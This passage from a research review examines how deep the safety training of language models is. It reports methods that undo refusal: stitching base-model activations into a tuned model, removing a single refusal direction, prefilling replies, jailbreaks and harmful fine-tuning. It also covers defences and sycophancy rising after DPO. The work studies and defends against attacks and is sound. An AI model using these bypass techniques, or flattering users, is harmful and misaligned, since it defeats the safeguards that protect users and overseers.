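Their other results do not support this. Refusal flipped later in Tülu than in any other pair in the main sweep. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, refusal flipped early and sycophancy also returned early. The controlled refusal models all had supervised training, but their results ranged from a flip at layer 12 to no flip at all.

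Sycophancy is an awkward test of depth because later training can increase it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often OLMo-3-7B agreed with users at each stage of its training. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. It also depended on the choice of preference data, so even models trained with the same method may have learned different things about agreeing with users.

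A fair comparison would train the same base model on the same data with each method. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematical reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 40.0% to 69.2% with supervised fine-tuning and to 71.4% with reinforcement learning. But its score on common-sense questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% with supervised fine-tuning, and only to 76.1% with reinforcement learning.

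Shi and colleagues used crosscoders to compare the features of base and tuned models. Most features were common to both, but supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised ones, whereas reinforcement learning changed the base model's features less. Some of the added features may be artefacts, because the crosscoders use the kind of sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues showed can make shared features look exclusive to one model.

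*RL's Razor* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a different measure. It compared the activations of tuned models with those of their base model on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA that uses only nearest neighbours. Models tuned by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, while supervised models with similar accuracy on the new task diverged much further from the base model.

If refusal training works the same way, reinforcement learning should leave a model more compatible with its base, and stitching might reverse the training's effects more cleanly. Sharma and Trivedi suggest nearly the opposite. A model can still behave more safely after reinforcement learning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that supervised safety training of reasoning models gave inconsistent gains that depended on the dataset, and that reinforcement learning balanced safety and reasoning better.

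The wording of the training examples can matter too. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied why removing one direction is often enough to stop refusal. When every refusal in the training data begins with the same token, the training signal for that first token pushes activations in much the same direction. Labunets measures the variety of a matrix M, with one row per example, by its stable rank:

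stable rank = ‖M‖²_F / ‖M‖²₂

Here ‖M‖₂ is the matrix's largest singular value, which measures its strength along its main direction. For the matrix that records each refusal's first token, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with "I" and 4 if four openings are equally common. In experiments on OLMo-2-1B, when refusals had more varied openings, the activations had higher stable ranks and removing a single direction did less to stop refusal.

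### Training a model to recover from a stitch

Sharma and Trivedi also used stitching to train a model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 70 harmful prompts and supplied the base model's activations at layer 10, for the prompt and the first ten tokens of the reply. They then removed the stitch and trained the model to continue with "Wait, I shouldn't help with this" and a refusal. They included harmless prompts in the training data to keep it from refusing too much.

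The table compares this recovery training with other defences trained on the same harmful prompts. Harmful-prefix training, from Qi and colleagues, teaches the model to refuse after a harmful opening written in ordinary text. Latent adversarial training teaches it to refuse despite activation disturbances chosen to cause harmful replies. The first three columns of results give the percentage of harmful requests refused. The last column gives the percentage of prompts answered in XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that sound dangerous.

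| Training | Stitch for ten tokens | Stitch for whole reply | Text jailbreaks | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 35.3 | 51.0 | 87.6 |
| More refusal examples | 60.6 | 43.5 | 68.5 | 85.6 |
| Recovery training | 95.4 | 65.1 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Harmful-prefix training | 96.9 | 83.8 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 98.4 | 97.9 | 88.2 | 36.8 |

The rise from 54.8% to 95.4% mostly reflects greater token depth. After ten tokens, the model uses its own early layers again and only has to recover from a bad start. When the stitch lasted for the whole reply, recovery training raised refusal only to 65.1%. Harmful-prefix training did better on this test even though it never used a stitch. Still, 65.1% is well above the untrained model's 35.3%, so the layers after the stitch had become better at refusing from the base model's activations.

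Recovery training scored 6 percentage points better than extra refusal examples against 26 kinds of text jailbreak, but the score for the extra examples varied by about 7 points between training runs. Recovery training reduced the model's helpfulness much less than latent adversarial training, after which the model answered only 36.8% of the XSTest prompts and its score on following instructions fell from 62.5% to 43.1%. Combining recovery training with a harmful prefix gave the best balance, with 96.0% refusal under the ten-token stitch and 82.4% of the harmless prompts answered.

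No defence worked for Llama-2-7B-Chat when the stitch lasted for the whole reply. The highest refusal rate after any training method was 4.7%, though some of the other replies were probably degenerate.

Greater token depth may not survive further fine-tuning, either. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested a model with "deep alignment" that refused 90% of the time even 100 tokens into a harmful reply. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, it refused only 10% of the time. A simple classifier could still detect the harm from the model's activations, so the fine-tuning had broken the link between recognising harm and refusing.

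### Reasoning before refusing

Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, is meant to make safety deeper by teaching a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies a version in which a stronger "teacher" model sees a request with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and a reply. The researchers filter these examples, remove the policy and train a smaller "student" model on the rest, so the student has to recall the rules itself.

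The method made the students harder to jailbreak. An attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompts succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 68% of the time before this training and 18% after it. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the success rate fell only from 88% to 68%.

Pathmanathan and Huang then looked for traces of the original student in the remaining unsafe replies. They ran the original and trained students on the same prompt and reply, and measured the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at the last token. The similarity tended to be higher for unsafe replies. They therefore generated eight replies to each prompt and kept the one with the lowest similarity at layer 12. This cut the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three benchmarks, whereas picking a reply at random made almost no difference. The method still worked after the students were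 also trained with reinforcement learning.

They attribute the unsafe replies to behaviour retained from the "base" model. But all the students were instruction-tuned models with some safety training, so the comparison is not with a purely pretrained model. The similarity may also have a simpler cause, which is that training changes a model most on text like its training examples. These examples were careful reasoning followed by safe answers. Unsafe replies look less like them, so the two models' activations could differ less on those replies whether or not the behaviour was retained. Stitching the original student's activations into the trained student would be a more direct test.

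In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did start from base models. They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected replies. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Base | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
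|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, StrongREJECT | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildJailbreak | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrongREJECT | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |

Reasoning helped a great deal on StrongREJECT in two of the models but little on WildJailbreak. ORPO had the lowest rates throughout, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method because the training data also differed. The supervised models were trained on 4,000 safety prompts mixed with 16,000 harmless ones, whereas ORPO was trained on 11,179 examples from the safety dataset.

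Nguyen and colleagues found that training with reasoning changed how refusal develops across the layers. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in particular layers after ordinary supervised training and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning, which they interpret as a more distributed form of refusal. Timing may also explain the result. If they measured activations at the end of the prompt, as is usual for refusal directions, the reasoning model had not yet written the text in which it decides whether to refuse. That would fit *ShallowDefend*'s finding that divergence peaks near the decision.

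### Safety training during pretraining

A stitch can only return a model to its base model's behaviour, so changing the base model is another way to make safety survive. Safety training during pretraining could therefore protect against a stitch without making the later tuning any deeper. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B, which is already cautious, seems to protect against a stitch in this way.

Several studies have tried to align models during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents to the pretraining text. This made models better aligned before any later training and complemented that training, with only a marginal effect on general abilities. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that starting earlier is not always better. Models were more robust to optimised jailbreak prompts when they trained on safe text for the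 first 20% or 60% of pretraining and the interventions began after that than when they trained only on safe text for all of pretraining.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that training on safe text is not enough to make a model safe, because models can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which the only harmful answers say which drug would cause a given injury. They removed those answers from one small model's training data but left in descriptions of side effects. After safety tuning, the model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when the researchers supplied the start of its reply. Removing the descriptions of side effects as well almost eliminated the harmful answers, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

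Their alternative is to train the model to monitor itself. They pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on ordinary web text, in which a short label after each passage of up to about 100 words marked the passage as safe or unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning then used the same labels. This model recognised 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for a model that saw the labels only in fine-tuning, and its self-checking lasted longer under harmful fine-tuning. It was also trained on far more labels, so the advantage may come from the amount of safety training as much as from its timing.

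The durability depended heavily on what the company running the model could do. In the main tests, Li and colleagues assumed that it could mix a few of its own examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and make the model begin each reply with a safety check. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 7% of the time with these two measures and 79.5% of the time without them, as with a model that anyone can download.
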